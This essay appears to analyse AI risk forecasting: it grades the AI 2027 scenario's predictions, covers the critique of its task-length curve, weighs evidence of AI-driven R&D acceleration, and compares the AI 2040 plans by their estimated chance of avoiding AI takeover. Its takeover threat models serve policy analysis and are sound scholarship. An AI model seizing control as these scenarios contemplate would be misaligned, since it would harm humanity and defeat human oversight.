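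This also affects which side seems to have the burden of proof. Concerned participants trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more. One reader of the study suggested that their position requires such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another reader thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and counted it against this one that it had not persuaded people with good forecasting records. The concerned group instead said that survival requires many things to go right. The dispute is partly about which outcome forecasters should break into steps, and as with Carlsmith's six premises, that choice can raise or lower the estimate.

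Finally, surveys of experts partly measure who chose to study AI risk and whom the organisers invited. People who consider AI harmless, or expect it to remain limited for a century, seldom become leaders in AI safety. People who work on existing harms such as bias are unlikely to attend a summit on existential risk. One critic of the February 2026 survey guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts could still be right, since people who study a danger may have good reasons for concern.

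Peer pressure could strengthen the effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that online debate has become tribal, with labels such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Someone who has accepted such a label may find it socially difficult to change their estimate.

An expert's profession seems to affect their forecasts less than one might expect. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Those questions were mostly about AI's progress and adoption, so the professions may disagree more about existential risk.

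## How have earlier forecasts compared with events?

Most estimates of AI risk concern events that may be decades away. Takeoff forecasts also imply predictions about the next year or two, and people can already check some of these. *AI 2027* is the easiest to check because it gave dated figures, from mid-2025 onwards, for test scores, revenue, computing power and AI's contribution to research.

### Grading *AI 2027*

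In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each quantity a pace, which is its actual rate of change divided by the rate the scenario predicted, so a pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, so a rise predicted to take about two months took about six, a pace well under a half.

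Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo summarise as roughly 65%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the category average is the better guide.

| Item | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
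| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one curve, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |
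| AI's speedup of software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |

The speedup forecast scored badly mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of what the speedup had been in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from correcting the starting point, rather than from slow progress during the year.

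With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, but by then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date, so the February and August figures are averages of different sets of predictions. The dropped predictions presumably included SWE-bench Verified, one of the clearest misses.

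The forecasters convert a pace into dates by dividing the time between April 2025 and each event in the scenario by that pace. They treat the scenario's takeoff as lasting from the start to the end of 2027.

| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | 12 months |
| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 | 13 months |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | 16 months |
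| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | 18 months |

The last column is the least reliable because it lengthens takeoff by the same factor as the years before it, although takeoff depends on things the grading barely covers, such as how fast AI's research taste improves. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for this, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

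The AI Futures Project judged most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, including unreliable personal assistants and increasingly independent coding agents. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would probably have heard if that had happened. The scenario also had China about six months behind the leading American company, and the real gap was about seven. This is only one case of a forecast being wrong about a government while nearly right about its country's technology, but the comparison of strategies depends heavily on predicting governments.

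A pace below 1 can still match what members of the *AI 2027* team expected, because some of their own forecasts were slower than the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time of publication. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, which corresponds to a constant pace of about a third of the scenario's speed.

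### The dispute over the curve

The grading includes two scores for task length because the team's originally published graph did not show what its model predicted. The mismatch came to light during a long critique by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. The critique covers the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, which marks the start of takeoff, but it does not cover the takeoff forecast.

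One of the model's two methods extrapolated the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They started it at 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The time needed for n doublings is then:

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

The formula never gives more than 45 months, however large n becomes, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029. The starting point hardly matters. Getting from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a person ten years (at 2,000 working hours a year) requires about 16 doublings and 37 months. If AI could initially manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, which are sixty billion times shorter, the same formula would give 45 months, eight months longer.

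The answer depends far more on the 10%, for which the original model allowed no uncertainty:

| Each doubling takes | Months from 15-minute to ten-year tasks |
|---|---|
| The same time as the last | 73 |
| 5% less | 51 |
| 10% less | 37 |
| 15% less | 28 |

These figures exclude any speedup of research by AI, which the full model added. The caption on the published graph gave 15%, while the model used 10%.

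The forecasters argued for an accelerating curve mainly on the grounds that long tasks need few skills that medium ones don't. They guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI learns from examples, and examples of short tasks are much more plentiful. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two thirds faster than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated the gain from AI tools at 3–30%.

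Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out and accepted parts of it. He agreed to remove an argument that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, if it supported any. A revised model allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. Lifland also plotted simulations that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the published graph did not represent them. At the end of 2025, growth in task length was slightly ahead of a typical simulation from this group but a third slower than the graph showed.

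The forecast dates could still be right. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which is faster than the 4.5 months at the start of the criticised curve. But a trend can be faster without accelerating. titotal fitted two curves to METR's earlier data, and one gave infinite task length by 2030 while the other gave a task length of a few months. Because both curves fitted the data almost equally well, the forecast rested on the arguments for one shape or the other. Forecasts of takeoff length must also rest on such arguments, because the length depends on whether each doubling of progress comes sooner than the last, and there are no past data on takeoff.

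### How the team's forecasts moved

The model that replaced this one in December 2025 put full coding automation about three to five years later. Disappointing data on task length can't have been the reason, since task length was keeping up with the old model's fast runs. The change was mostly one of method. Over the next eight months the forecasts moved back towards the present:

| Median for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
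|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives four reasons for the April change. Two were new evidence. METR had released a better version of its task-length measurements, and three new models had continued the fast trend. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The fourth reason was a judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he lowered this threshold to one year, though no measurement showed that one year was right. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is a third of the total shift.

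By August the AI Futures Project considered this uncertainty one of the method's "huge weaknesses", along with the disagreement over the shape of the curve. It added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

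This method is much less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but it requires an estimate of current uplift, and estimates differ. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the forecast arrival of the automated coder by about a year.

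All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, but the same few people guessed the inputs to every method. The team acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift inputs.

Two other August changes concern takeoff more directly. The first corrects the method by including the time needed to train a new AI before a better algorithm can have its full effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The second draws on new data from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, which led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had already assumed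 this, but others hadn't thought much about it, so a small part of the change in their dates since 2025 may come from answering a slightly different question.

### What Anthropic's acceleration could reveal

METR's assessment of Anthropic could inform estimates of the AI R&D speedup at the start of takeoff. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

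Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't examine the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

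The part of the acceleration that matters for takeoff is the part AI itself caused, which METR guessed was about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for only 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Applying that to METR's 80% gives 44%. If progress doubled, AI alone would then have sped it up by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.7 if its share is 80%.

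In a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a more radical doubt. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by trial and error to work through problems at length. Nobody attributed that jump to AI doing research. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. A one-off gain like that would not be evidence for or against feedback.

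If a new training method caused the acceleration, progress should settle at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. A single change of slope can't show which explanation is right, though another year of data might.

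Mowshowitz also thinks METR's finding puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while the scenario's own grading put the research speedup far behind its forecast. The two assessments use different quantities. METR's doubling is in the overall rate of progress, relative to 2024 and most of 2025. The scenario's speedup, which Lifland told AXRP was 1.5 in early 2026, covers only software progress and is relative to people working without AI.

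### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss measures something narrower, but more cleanly. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

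These data could help to estimate how quickly effective compute is growing. They could also help to estimate the returns to software research, but only if combined with figures for research staff and computing power, because a bigger training run lowers loss just as a better algorithm does.

Capabilities did not improve seven times as fast either. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite nearly three years of large improvements (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Those improvements came mostly from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and stressed that loss leaves out this later training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability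 scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

The sudden change in February 2026 also has a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using plenty of spare computing power. On that account, the steep part of the curve is a catch-up that will end. Others suspect a measurement problem, since OpenAI admits that its test sample was small. METR's researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which would explain why loss broke from its trend while capability indices did not (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

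Even capability measures don't all show acceleration. Epoch AI checked four metrics for acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of them. The test behind that metric gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, which may be why progress on that metric stayed on its old trend.

### Measuring research taste

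The time from automated coder to superhuman AI researcher depends largely on research taste, and benchmarks and loss are poor guides to that. The P-Zero evaluation that influenced Lifland is a better guide. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in the evaluation's preliminary results, at least on tasks with verifiable answers. If that holds for research in general, this first part of takeoff could be short. But good judgement on such tasks may be easier for AI than coming up with a new idea worth testing.

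A harder test would ask models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-invented one they had not seen. If models that write excellent code did badly on this test, that would be evidence for a longer first stretch of takeoff. Forecasting takeoff also requires knowing how fast scores rise, so researchers would have to repeat the test with newly discovered methods as models improved.

### Why outcome probabilities escape scoring

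The world will try each strategy at most once, so the outcome will be weak evidence about any forecaster's probability. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover in a race, and Greenblatt gives 55%. If the world races and avoids takeover, Greenblatt will have given that outcome 5.5 times the probability that Kokotajlo did, and if AI takes over, Kokotajlo will have given it twice the probability that Greenblatt did. Either result would be some evidence about whose judgement was better, but neither would show that 10% or 55% was right. It would take observations of about 80 independent takeoffs to distinguish reliably between Lifland's 25% for the race and his 40% for a slowdown by the leading company.

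Comparisons between strategies are even harder to test. Lifland puts the chance of a good outcome at 72% if the United States and China sign a verified treaty, 47 points higher than if they race. The case for the treaty rests on that difference, but nobody will be able to observe it, because whichever path the two countries take, we won't see how the other would have turned out.

The odds that each plan happens are easier to check. Larsen gives the race a 50% chance and Lifland gives it 25%. By the early 2030s one of them will look better informed about politics, though that would not show which of them understands alignment.

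The grading of *AI 2027* can't settle whether a good record on near-term questions is a reason to trust a forecaster on distant ones. The graded part is about revenue, test scores and chips, which follow trends that forecasters can extrapolate, and they can correct their forecasts every few months. The chance of takeover depends on how AI far more capable than any today will behave and how governments will respond, and forecasters can't make such corrections along the way. Someone who trusts short-range records should move towards the superforecasters, whose estimates of extinction risk were about an eighth of the AI experts', while someone who thinks the skill doesn't carry over has no reason to.

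## Which conclusions can the estimates support?

Plan A could still be the safest plan in Lifland's table even if his 72% estimate for it is far too high. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about alignment will probably be too pessimistic about every plan, and an error that shifts all the estimates in the same direction can leave their order unchanged. Lifland can therefore disclaim the exact numbers and still hold that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D.

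### Do the authors agree on the order?

*AI 2040* gives estimates from six authors, who all consider Plan A safer than a race. Each puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 70% or higher under Plan A and 55% or lower under Plan D, a difference of at least 15 percentage points.

They agree much less about Plan C, the slowdown by the leading company. Since every author's figure for Plan A is between 70% and 81%, we can work out how far ahead of Plan C each of them could place it:

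| Author | Chance of avoiding takeover under Plan C | Lead of Plan A over Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Larsen | about 30% | 40 to 51 points |
| Lifland, Dean | about 50% | 20 to 31 points |
| Halstead | about 67% | 3 to 14 points |
| Greenblatt | about 80% | −10 to 1 point |

By Greenblatt's figures, Plan A is at best about one percentage point safer than Plan C, and it may be more dangerous. He might have been comparing a well-run Plan C with treaty attempts of mixed quality. In 2025, he put the risk of takeover at only 7% under his own version of Plan A, which started from strong international cooperation. According to Zvi, he also told readers that Plan A was the best plan anyone had written up. These views would be consistent if he expects Plan A to prevent wars or dictatorships that Plan C would allow. But while some of the authors believe Plan A is much better than Plan C at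 preventing takeover, at least one probably doesn't.

### If alignment is easier or harder

To see how the ranking depends on the difficulty of alignment, we can multiply the odds of avoiding takeover by the same factor under every plan. In the table, "10 times harder" means we divide Lifland's odds by 10.

| Plan | 100 times harder | 10 times harder | Lifland's median | 10 times easier | 100 times easier |
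|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5% | 20% | 72% | 96% | 99.6% |
| C+ | 0.8% | 8% | 45% | 89% | 98.8% |
| D | 0.3% | 3% | 25% | 77% | 97.1% |
| Lead of A over D | 2 points | 17 points | 47 points | 19 points | 3 points |

The ranking of the plans can't change in this model, because multiplying all the odds by the same number preserves it. But the choice of plan matters much less if alignment is very easy or very hard, so a plan's other drawbacks can decide whether it is better. If alignment is 100 times easier, a treaty that raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by four percentage points would do more harm than good. Zvi agrees with a reader who similarly argued that the case for Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough that the world needs the plan, and easy enough that researchers can finish before the agreement unravels.

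### A break-even example

A government can decide to seek a treaty, but it can't decide that China will sign. Suppose the United States can either regulate its own companies, which is Plan C+, or try for Plan A. The attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a race. By Lifland's medians, trying for Plan A gives the better chance of avoiding takeover if:

72p + 25(1 − p) > 45

This requires p to be above 20/47, or about 43%. For a great future, the condition is 42p + 10(1 − p) > 25, so p must be above about 47%.

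The 3–15% odds that Plan A happens account for the possibility that no government tries, so they are not estimates of p. Someone who gives a 20% chance that the United States seriously seeks a treaty, and a 50% chance that it gets one if it tries, would put the overall odds at 10%, but their p would be 50%, which is enough to justify the attempt.

The threshold also depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt:

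| Result of a failed attempt | Chance of avoiding takeover | p needed to beat Plan C+ |
|---|---|---|
| Something worse than a race | 15% (invented) | 53% |
| Plan D | 25% | 43% |
| Plan C | 40% | 16% |
| Plan C+ | 45% | Anything above 0% |

A government that can fall back on domestic regulation therefore has little to lose by seeking a treaty, unless the attempt uses up time or goodwill. Regulating domestically first, as the AI Futures Project later suggested, would move the United States from the second row of this table towards the last row.

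Combining these estimates could also count failure twice, because Lifland's 72% covers attempts of varying quality and may already include some treaties that collapse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the team's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the 72% includes those failures, China needs to be at least 43% likely to sign. If it leaves them out, and each of them ends as badly as a race, only 52% of signed treaties count as successes, and China needs to be at least 82% likely to sign. The correct figure is probably between the two, but readers can't tell where without knowing what the 72% includes.

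Using another author's numbers can change the answer just as much. Suppose the safe option is Plan C and a failed attempt again ends in a race. With Kokotajlo's figures, seeking a treaty is worthwhile if p is above about a third, but with Greenblatt's, p would have to be at least 96%, even if he gives Plan A the highest figure of any author.

### The comparison problem

Part of the 47-point gap between Plan A and Plan D may come from the kind of government that would sign such a treaty, rather than from the treaty itself.

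An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose governments are either capable or distracted, and 85% of those that adopt Plan A are capable, compared with 20% of those that race.

| Plan | Avoids takeover, capable government | Avoids takeover, distracted government | Average for governments that choose the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 55% | 72% |
| D | 45% | 20% | 25% |

The averages match Lifland's medians, but switching plans improves the chance of a good outcome by only 30 percentage points for a capable government and 35 for a distracted one. The other 12 to 17 points of the gap between the averages arise because capable governments choose Plan A more often.

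The bias could also run the other way. If governments sign only after a frightening accident, the treaty will tend to exist in worlds where alignment is hard. Plan A's average would then be lower than in a typical world, and the table would understate the treaty's benefit.

The break-even example has the same problem, because its 25% chance of avoiding takeover after a failed attempt comes mostly from governments that never tried. A government that sought a treaty and didn't get it would probably race more cautiously. If its chance of avoiding takeover were 35%, the break-even threshold would fall from 43% to 27%.

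The scenario makes the problem worse because it assumes that the American government chooses well throughout. Friedman objects that authors who want to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change it depends on. This is a good objection to using the scenario as evidence that Plan A is achievable, but a weaker objection to the estimate of what would happen if governments adopted the plan.

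Plan A has also had far more attention than its rivals. Larsen says nobody has publicly worked through the alternatives in nearly as much depth, which makes them hard to compare and leaves more room for hidden contradictions. One author told readers that he had put less detail into the chapters on Plans B and S and left their endings ambiguous. This difference in detail could favour either Plan A or its rivals. Detailed work exposes a plan's faults, but *AI 2040* reflects a year spent repairing the faults found in Plan A, and nobody did the same for sabotage or a halt.

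A forecaster can reduce these biases by estimating the effect of each plan under the same government. For example, she could imagine a president who is about to choose to race, suppose that a last-minute offer from Beijing changes the decision, and keep everything else the same.

### What the critics dispute

Richard Ngo, who advised the team writing *AI 2040*, published the essay *Selective Optimism* alongside it. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and objects that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. The most important example is the ending, in which people hand control to AI in 2040. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. Zvi says the authors would too, but he thinks any story about the future has to mix hopes with realism.

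This affects how to read "great future". Someone who considers a handover in 2040 reckless, or wrong in itself, will not accept Lifland's 42% even if they agree with him about every event leading up to the handover. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing over to AI and isn't at least as doomed as handing over.

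Ngo also questions the assumption that the United States and China will race. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, and thinks this will make both governments cautious. If he is right, Plan C+ looks better than in Lifland's table, because fear that China will keep going is the main limit on a domestic slowdown. Zvi replies that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and would dismiss a scenario that ignored the two countries' distrust. That is a reason to include a race in the scenario, but it doesn't show that the forecast is correct. Other critics think the scenario underestimates the distrust. One, whom Zvi quotes, believes that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that preserved an American lead, which would make p very small.

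Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to scenarios in general. He argues that a writer can choose assumptions that lead to the preferred outcome, and that vivid detail makes the result seem more coherent than it is. He compares the chain of disputed assumptions behind Plan A to a highly leveraged bet. The team's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says that writing a coherent scenario is very hard because ideas that looked good separately often turned out to contradict each other. It concedes that the format blurs prediction and recommendation, and points to a supplement on the plan's assumptions that tries to separate them.

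Writing out a scenario is useful because it can reveal that a plan is impossible, but a plan that passes this test could still be very unlikely to work. The scenario's coherence is therefore a reason to include Plan A in the comparison, but it is little help in judging whether the plan's chance of avoiding takeover is 72% or 40%.

Krier's other main objection is that the team worries too much about the power of companies and too little about the power of governments, which would gain the authority to inspect data centres, limit computing power and forbid lines of research. The team answers that an American president can already commandeer a company or block its exports, and that Plan A would let the public see what only the government and the companies can see now. It also argues that spreading development among more companies and countries would make power less concentrated.

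The reply is more convincing about inspection than about control, because a permanent body that decides which research to allow would be new. We can use Lifland's medians to estimate how serious the danger would have to be to change the ranking. They imply that about 58% of the futures that avoid takeover under Plan A are great. Plan A would lose its lead over Plan C+ if that share fell below 35%, and over Plan D if it fell below 14%. Someone who shares Krier's fears could reasonably put the share below 35%, but putting it below 14% would mean expecting Plan A to lead to tyranny or some other serious failure in most of the cases where it prevents takeover.

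Critics also dispute the economics. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that the economic case is weak even for readers who accept the technological one. He suggests that one plainly absurd premise justifies treating the whole scenario as absurd, much as a jury may disregard a witness who lies once. Krier doubts that output could grow by 50% in 2032, and says the team moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that firms can legally and reliably use in place of workers. The team replies that it has explained its growth forecasts at length and that Krier doesn't engage with the explanations.

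If the growth forecast is exaggerated, that alone doesn't change the chance of takeover. Zvi agrees with another commentator that slower growth would leave the recommendations largely intact. But growth affects the politics of the plan, because the scenario relies on large payments to the public to keep the agreement popular. If the money arrives ten years late, the treaty may collapse first. The economic objection therefore matters more for p, and for how many treaties collapse, than for how dangerous a race would be.

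All the plans in the table also rest on the assumption that superintelligence is near unless somebody stops it. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is the real dispute between the authors and their critics, and says he doesn't know which side is right. Zvi, who expects superintelligence soon, accepts that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. Someone who gives only a 20% chance to the kind of world in the table should count Plan A's 47-point lead over the race as about 9 points, and then subtract the harm the plan would do in the other 80% of cases.

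Buterin suggests that the two sides should agree now on which events would justify a slowdown, such as AI-driven pandemics or unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept the deal because each expects to be proved right. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious.

### The case for a halt

The table leaves out what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider the best option. If Bensinger and colleagues are right that current methods lead to extinction, extra years help only if people use them to find different methods or decide not to build superintelligence. Their colleague Nate Soares thinks Plan S has a real chance.

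A halt doesn't fit well in Lifland's table. Takeoff may never start during a halt, so there is no obvious takeoff length, and the chance of a good outcome depends on what people do when the halt ends. A halt that collapses after ten years might lead to Plan D, while one that lasts might lead to something like Plan A with better preparation.

We can still estimate how reliable a halt would have to be to beat Plan A, which gives a 72% chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose a long halt eventually gives a 90% chance, while a failed one leads to a race with a 25% chance. The halt must then be at least 72% likely to last long enough. Now suppose alignment is ten times harder, so that Plan A gives 20% and the race 3%. If a long halt would still give 60%, because researchers could start again with safer methods, it needs only a 30% chance of lasting to beat Plan A. Pessimism about alignment therefore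 strengthens the case for a halt, even for someone who thinks the halt will probably fail.

The 90% and 60% are invented, and the main disagreement is over what they should be, because that depends on what people would do with the time. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader proposed using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether and how to build superintelligence. A co-author replied that doing this for most of the population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a ban on AI development held for a century. He thought other changes, such as better public debate and widely available lie detectors, could also leave the world better prepared.

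The absence of Plan S from the table is not evidence against a halt. Adding it would require estimates of how long a halt would last, how much better prepared the world would be afterwards, and what would happen if the halt ended early.

### Should governments use such numbers?

Some critics think governments shouldn't use probabilities like these at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of similar cases for AI causing human extinction. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but a good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't show that someone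 can tell a 1% risk of an unprecedented event from a 0.01% risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a democratic government to give people reasons they could accept for restricting their freedom. A contested guess about extinction is a poor reason, they argue, particularly if the restrictions are burdensome. They would rather have governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

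*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects the numerical estimates of takeover risk but still treats AI as important, comparing it with electricity and the internet. It predicts that AI will transform society over decades, at a pace that depends on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and favours policies that make society more resilient. So someone can agree that AI is transformative without accepting probabilities of takeover.

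The opposing argument is that a government that refuses to state a number still has to make the judgement. If it chooses Plan C+ over seeking a treaty, and expects a failed attempt at a treaty to lead to a race, it is acting as if p were below about 43% or as if Lifland's figures were wrong. Critics can't tell which unless it says so. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Zvi quotes, opposes giving new institutions a lot of power without an extremely clear vision of the risks and the solutions. His position also rests on a guess, that waiting for clarity is less dangerous than acting without it.

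Waiting for better estimates may not help either. Irving (2026) warns in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will arrive too late. He also puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, an estimate with all the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But if he is right about the timing, a government that waits for a reliable probability will have made its choice by default.

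Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If *AI 2040* had only said that Plan A was "much safer", nobody could have noticed that Greenblatt's figures leave almost no gap between Plan A and Plan C. The *AI 2040* team defends scenarios on similar grounds, saying that writing one forces people to make real claims about the future, which most AI policy papers avoid.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Lifland's 72% isn't a measured risk, and a government couldn't cite it as one to justify a burdensome restriction. But someone has to supply the estimates for their own test, which is whether a policy makes sense across a range of them. Some policies pass easily, such as the secure hardware, pandemic protection and more reliable software that Buterin lists, which are all useful whether or not superintelligence is near. A treaty that limits AI for a decade is harder to judge, because it would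 be a serious mistake if the danger is tiny and might be essential if the danger is large. Deciding on such a treaty requires some view of which is more likely. A published table lets others examine that view, whether or not they share it.

### How to read such a table

Interpreting an estimate starts with its condition. "72% under Plan A" could mean that a government attempts the plan, that China signs, or that the treaty lasts, and the break-even example shows how much the difference matters. The condition may also imply a wiser government or an early date, either of which could improve the outcome independently of the plan.

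The next thing to check is where the takeoff starts and ends. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) warns that the usual end points, human-level AI and superintelligence, are both very hard to define. She proposes measuring physical effects instead, such as how many years of progress at the old human pace fields like batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year. She also suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI to arrive soon but transform the world slowly. They could accept a one-year takeoff between two levels of mental ability and still see little reason for a treaty, so a table that gives only that length won't explain why they reject the strategy it recommends.

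The spread should include estimates from people outside the team. Six people who wrote a document together have read the same arguments and heard each other's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers. Their disagreements are more informative because they persisted despite the discussion.

A more precise forecast is of little use for a decision if informed people's estimates all fall on the same side of the value at which the decision would change. If their estimates fall on both sides, it helps to find the belief that separates them and ask who knows most about it. For an attempt at Plan A, that belief may be about what China would sign, and a diplomat could be a better guide to that than an AI forecaster.
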